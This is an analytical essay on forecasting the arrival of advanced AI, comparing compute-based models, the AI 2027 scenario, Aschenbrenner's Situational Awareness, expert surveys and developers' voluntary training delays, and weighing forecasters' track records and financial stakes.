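The milestones differ, so the sizes of these shifts are easier to compare than the dates. The largest shifts come from changing the assumption about how much effective compute a given level of ability requires, which is also what forecasters know least about. A slowdown in compute growth matters most for milestones that are still far off when it starts.

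Assumptions about automated research can matter as much as any of these. With median settings, the AI Futures Project's previous model, built for its *AI 2027* scenario, predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, and its new model predicted one in December 2031. The project attributes about two of the five years to assuming that early automation has less effect, and about one year each to slower growth in compute and staff, limits on experiments, and new parameter estimates. Most of the change came from modelling choices rather than new evidence about AI.

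Better data on supply can move dates just as far in the other direction. Davidson's 2023 model originally gave a median of 2040. Compute then grew and algorithms improved faster than Davidson had assumed, and updating those inputs moves the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

### Deliberate delay

All these forecasts assume that developers go as fast as they can. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety progress by January. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

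Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the six-week pause postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 5% to 7% of its length, and thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The delay is shorter than the pause mainly because research continues. Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale work, so the company can keep improving its algorithms and start the January run with better ones.

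In the simple example, stopping all growth in effective compute everywhere for six weeks would push every later date back by six weeks and lower the chance of arrival by the start of 2030 by about one percentage point. A year-long stop would lower that chance by 10 points. A year-long stop in the 2030s would lower the chance of arrival by a later date by only about 4 points, because effective compute would be growing more slowly by then.

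Rules that slow the research itself have a larger effect. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept this up throughout the acceleration, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei has proposed that legislation require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Applied to every improvement from January 2027, that would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The delays add up because the wait recurs with each new model. These estimates are medians of very wide distributions, and the forecasting model that produced them has had its predicted dates shift by years.

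Delays can also be involuntary. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said a security breach involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the AI Futures Project's proposal to postpone superintelligence until 2040, partly by slowing research. The simple example shows roughly what it would take to delay even human-level AI that long. With the narrower range, keeping the chance of arrival between the start of 2027 and 2040 down to 10% would mean holding growth in effective compute to about 1.2x a year. Chip performance per dollar alone improves roughly 1.4x to 1.5x a year, so developers would have to cut spending on training runs even if algorithms stopped improving.

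## Testing the method against past forecasts and present disagreement

A compute-based forecast predicts how much compute developers will use and what the resulting systems will be able to do, and it assumes a link between the two. All three need to be assessed separately, because a forecaster can be badly wrong about compute and still be right that AI will improve enormously.

### OpenAI's 2018 trend

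OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5x a year, for a total increase of more than 300,000-fold. OpenAI aimed to estimate each run's compute within a factor of two or three, which is accurate enough to measure growth on that scale.

The measurement was fine, but the trend didn't last. OpenAI thought the trend could continue for several more years and called it "a mistake to be confident this trend won't continue in the short term". According to *“AI and Compute” trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, the compute used in the largest runs less than doubled between 2018 and 2021, whereas the trend implied about ten doublings. If the 2018 trend had held, a run as large as Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP would have come in early 2021, and by mid-2025 the largest run would have used about 2.4e31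 FLOP, almost 50,000 times as much.

A simple cost check would have helped. Eight weeks after OpenAI's post, Carey (2018) argued that growth this fast would quickly become unaffordable. OpenAI put the hardware for the largest runs at a few million dollars and the world's yearly hardware budget at $1 trillion. If the hardware cost $5 million and compute per dollar improved 1.4x a year, a single run on this trend would have cost the world's entire budget by early 2024. A cost check gives only the latest date by which a trend must end, and this growth stalled years before then.

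The line also finished with AlphaGo Zero, whose exceptional compute made the trend look steeper.

OpenAI advised preparing for systems far beyond those of 2018, which was good advice, but it made no specific prediction about ability. GPT-3, which came out in 2020, could write passable essays, yet by OpenAI's count it used only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, which played Go. More compute did improve language models, so the link between compute and ability held in a weak form. But nobody could have told from the size of the largest training run that compute would matter most for language.

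### Aschenbrenner's sum

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay, in June 2024. Its chapter *From GPT-4 to AGI* called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". The argument is a sum of three parts:

- training compute, growing about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year
- algorithmic efficiency, growing about another 0.5
- "unhobbling", meaning changes that turn a chatbot into an agent.

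The first two add up to a tenfold increase a year, or 10,000-fold over the four years after GPT-4. Aschenbrenner judged that the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4 had taken models from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-schooler, and he expected another step of that size by 2027.

The compute forecast has been very accurate. Training compute grew 0.48 orders of magnitude a year from GPT-4 (2.1e25 FLOP, March 2023) to GPT-6 Astra (1e27 FLOP, September 2026), or 0.59 orders of magnitude a year if Grok 4 is the endpoint instead. The rate of algorithmic progress, about 3.2x a year, is close to the usual estimate of 3x, but that estimate is too uncertain to confirm it.

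Ability is harder to grade, partly because 2027 hasn't arrived and partly because school ages are a poor scale for systems that prove famous theorems but fail most freelance projects. The link between compute and ability is even harder to grade. Unhobbling clearly happened, since reasoning and coding agents account for much of the progress since 2024. But Aschenbrenner gave it no number of its own, so almost any pace of improvement would have fitted his sum.

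Published scorecards mostly grade claims other than the link between compute and ability. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three major predictions on track, one clearly wrong (that open-source models would fade), two open and two too early to grade. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, confirms eight predictions about technology and rejects eight about politics. That result is a useful warning about the essay's geopolitics but has little bearing on whether compute predicts ability.

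*How did Leopold do* (2026), an evaluation that its author mostly left to Claude, names revenue as the clearest miss. Aschenbrenner had predicted annualised AI revenue of $100 billion by mid-2026, and the best figure in March was $60 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $105 billion by August. If the prediction was about the industry, revenue reached the predicted level at most a couple of months late. No single AI developer had reached $100 billion by the end of November.

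### AI 2027 in its first year

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story in which a fictional company automates coding in early 2027 and has superintelligence by the end of the year. It contains far more checkable numbers than the other two forecasts.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), the AI Futures Project graded its scenario's quantitative predictions and concluded that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the prediction, at about $20 billion a year rather than $18 billion.

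The 65% is an average over categories of prediction. The average over the 15 individual predictions is 75%, partly because seven of them are about compute, which was mostly on pace. The largest training run may have been an exception, since the authors' best guess was that nobody had done a training run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's. So in 2025 compute largely grew as predicted while ability lagged, which is evidence against the link between the two.

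*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside assessment, found in autumn 2025 that the scenario's mid-2025 predictions had come true about a month late. The predictions were only about five months old. If an event due after four and a half months takes five and a half, progress is running at about 80% of the predicted pace, which is still above the 65% figure.

### AI 2027 in its second year

The 2026 results are mixed. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $55 billion in annualised revenue by the end of the year, and Anthropic passed that in the third quarter. But the scenario's authors said that a central version of their 2025 model implied an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026. In November, Kinniment and colleagues measured 50% horizons of up to 27 hours. If the 80% horizon is a quarter of that, as it was for Claude Mythos Preview, it is about seven hours,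 which is four doublings short of the implied figure. At the current pace, those doublings would take about 15 months. Unreleased models are probably better and METR's tasks have become harder, but these two factors together would have to account for a 17-fold gap.

By another measure, the scenario now looks too slow. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's estimate for Anthropic to calculate that AI itself had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Crediting AI with 80% of a 0.9 increase gives about the same figure. They put that speedup five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028.

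In the update, a straight-line extrapolation of research taste gives July or September 2027, and extrapolating staff's reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. The AI Futures Model, restricted to simulations that match the 1.7, gives a median of February 2027. The agreement between these methods is less impressive than it looks because they rely heavily on evidence from one company, and two of them use the same METR report.

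That report's central number also depends heavily on how hard the test questions are assumed to be. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news account, METR recalculated the speedup under different assumptions about difficulty and got values from 1.1 to 2.9. With a speedup of 1.1, AI's contribution would be only about 1.08, and the five-month lead would disappear.

Even the Project's most aggressive forecast, made less than three months earlier, had put the chance of a speedup this large by November below 4%. Such an unlikely result should raise doubts about the measurement as well as the model. Lifland and colleagues tried to find what was wrong with the model but reached no firm conclusion.

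### The criticism of the model behind the scenario

The most detailed attack on *AI 2027* concerns its mathematics. *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, by a computational physicist, examines a curve to which the forecasters gave about 40% of the weight in one of their two methods. It starts from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months, and each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time for infinitely many doublings is

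4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5/0.1 = 45 months

So the horizon becomes infinite around the start of 2029, whatever its starting value. When one reader cut the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the model's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026, though the median moved to 2035.

The curve could still be a tolerable approximation for a few years, and the forecasters switched methods once the horizon was long enough. But the model hardly responds to how capable AI is today, so today's AI can't be much evidence for it. Another criticism was that the 10% was fixed, with no allowance for uncertainty. Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and changed the model. Its successor still usually assumes that doublings get easier, so this dispute continues.

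OpenAI's internal data also count against the scenario. Naam finds that 80% horizons in these data grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the scenario implies. This is more consistent with the shortfall in METR's horizons than with the acceleration at Anthropic.

### Why the grades count for less than they seem to

The track record contains very few independent cases. Aschenbrenner and the AI Futures Project extended many of the same trends over the same years, and both forecasts have been judged against the same handful of models. If reasoning models had come two years later, both would look worse. People also tend to grade famous forecasts, and a forecast that failed immediately is less likely to stay famous.

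Older forecasts provide a little more evidence. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* notes that Cotra's and Davidson's reports were close on spending and chips but far off on algorithms. Epoch AI's 2024 feasibility study forecast only the supply of compute, so even a perfectly accurate forecast would not test the link between compute and ability.

Revisions make it unclear which forecast to grade. AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) reports that the scenario's timeline matched lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing, but by publication none of the authors had 2027 as a median. The time-horizon grade also depends on the curve used for comparison. Progress in 2025 ran at 1.04 times the pace of a central curve from the model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve the authors had published, which contained an error.

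The Project's dates have since moved out and back again:

| Forecast made | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder, in the scenario | March 2027 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder, Kokotajlo's median | Late 2029 |
| Early 2026 | Automated Coder, Kokotajlo's median | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher, Kokotajlo | 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher, all authors | Likely in 2027 |

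The third row comes from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that the dates had hardly changed and that the team was somewhat more confident in them. Changing a forecast on new evidence is good practice, and the Project publishes its changes, which few forecasters do. But a forecaster who has named 2027, then 2029, then 2027 again can point to a correct forecast whichever of the two years proves right. It is fairer to score the probabilities held at each date, but there are too few of those so far.

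A prediction can also come true for the wrong reason. Claude Mythos Preview, which appeared in April 2026, gained about as much in two months as earlier Anthropic models had in six or more. The jump looked like the result of the feedback loop that *AI 2027* describes, but Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic as saying that the gains it could identify came from human research, without significant help from AI. Todd thought chance or an unusually large training run more likely than a feedback loop. Someone grading only the benchmark curve would have counted the jump as a success for the scenario, even though the feedback loop had not caused it.

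The scenario's early years depend much less on that mechanism than its later ones, according to a passage from Astral Codex Ten, the blog of co-author Scott Alexander, preserved on the wiki page *AI 2027*. The early predictions mostly extended benchmark trends, while the later ones need a contested theory of self-improvement, so success with the early ones is weak evidence for the later ones.

### Forecasts at the end of 2026

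| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | Minimal AGI, able to do what people typically can | 65% before 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that makes human AI researchers unnecessary | Likely in 2027 |
| Demis Hassabis | Full range of human cognitive abilities | Two to three years from October 2026 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI equal to the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
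| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

Legg and Hassabis disagree less than their dates suggest, because Legg's milestone is much easier and should come first. Digg, which reported Legg's forecast in November, describes the 65% figure as provisional.

Hassabis told an interviewer that he was "updating nearer and nearer", according to The Free Press Journal, but the date he forecasts has hardly moved since early 2025. *The case for AGI by 2030* records that he went from "as soon as 10 years" in autumn 2024 to "probably three to five years away" by January 2025. The middle of that later range is the start of 2029. The middle of his newer range, two to three years from October 2026, is spring 2029. This is arguably a point in his favour, since the forecast has barely slipped.

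Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, changed his mind more clearly. Earlier in 2026 he thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In his November essay *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, in large part because of how fast it has progressed in mathematics. The speed of that progress is a strong reason to expect AI to get very good at any research where a program can check the result. It is weaker support for "every field", because models still do badly at some research that is hard to score.

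Erdil gave his forecast in a debate that Patel published two weeks later. His median is 2040, but he sees about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. That outcome is very close to what Patel expects, even though Erdil is the best-known sceptic of short timelines on this list. In earlier essays for Epoch AI, Erdil argued that software progress depends on growing compute for experiments, so automating the researchers would not be enough by itself.

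thezvi comes between these positions. thezvi would be surprised, but not shocked, to see nothing close to a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2028, and complains that many of November's updates corrected a failure to update months earlier.

### Surveys and forecasting panels

Surveys have given much later dates. According to a commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030*, the median AI expert expected all human jobs to be automated by 2116, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in forecasting contests) expected AGI by 2081.

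The 2116 figure comes from an autumn 2023 survey by AI Impacts of researchers who had published at leading AI venues, which received 2,778 responses, a response rate of about 15%. Some respondents estimated when machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, regardless of when employers would adopt them. Others estimated when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply, and their median was 2047. An occupation consists of tasks, so a gap of 69 years makes little sense. It mostly shows that many respondents had no settled view. The median for tasks had also been 2060 only a year earlier.

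The superforecasters' date comes from a 2022 tournament with a recruited panel, so there is no comparable response rate. In the tournament, AGI would count as having arrived when the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirmed that it existed, an odd but definite test. Both forecasts were made before reasoning models existed, so while they are reasonable evidence of what careful people expected then, they are poor evidence of what the same people would say at the end of 2026.

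Shorter forecasts can be checked sooner. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, written with the AI Futures Project and the survey's organisers, AI Digest, reviews a panel's forecasts for the year ahead. The panel expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88% by the end of 2025, but it reached 81%. The panel also underestimated the combined revenue of leading AI companies by a factor of about two. Lowering all its forecasts to correct for optimism would therefore have made the revenue error worse.

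### The steps in dispute

None of these forecasters seriously disputes that training compute has grown several-fold a year. The arguments start further along the chain.

Legg and Hassabis use different standards for human performance, as do the two halves of the AI Impacts survey. A clearer question would settle that kind of difference, but more evidence about AI won't. Naam and the AI Futures Project disagree about how measured ability translates into useful work. If companies published enough records of which tasks agents finish, those records could settle much of that disagreement within a year or two.

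The widest disagreement, between Erdil and the Project, is about automated research. The slowdown in compute expected around 2030 matters little if software can keep improving quickly on a nearly fixed supply of chips. Otherwise, dates in the 2040s are reasonable. Although Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, one of his reasons for later dates in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* is that a shortage of compute from about 2028 could slow algorithmic progress more than he expected. He also distinguishes between when AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and when it actually does even half of them, which could explain why forecasts of "full automation" run later than forecasts of AGI.

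### Forecasters with a stake in the answer

Hassabis and Legg work for Google DeepMind, whose parent company raises and spends enormous sums on the prospect of powerful AI. Forecasts of short timelines help such companies attract money and staff, although they also make regulation more likely. Employees of these companies see unreleased models, so their forecasts deserve attention, but also suspicion because their employers can benefit from short timelines.

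Anthropic's record shows the problem. The commenter who cited the surveys points out that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said something much like AGI was two to three years away, and gave the same estimate some 20 months later. The company later went further and forecast "powerful AI", roughly a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave the company some credit for making a prediction, and put the chance of its coming true at 6%. As of December 2026, no public model meets Anthropic's description. But outsiders have also erred in the other direction. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt expected much less acceleration in 2026 than METR measured.

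Some forecasters who are independent of AI companies still have a stake in the outcome. Aschenbrenner founded an investment firm that bets on his forecast, according to the market-data company Stock Alarm. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* discloses that a member of the *AI 2027* team works for a venture firm with an early stake in Anthropic. Erdil co-founded Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI developers, yet his date is the latest in the table. The earliest date for automated research comes from a nonprofit that wants AI companies to stop. Its members have a cause to promote, but unlike Hassabis and Legg, they aren't paid by an AI company.
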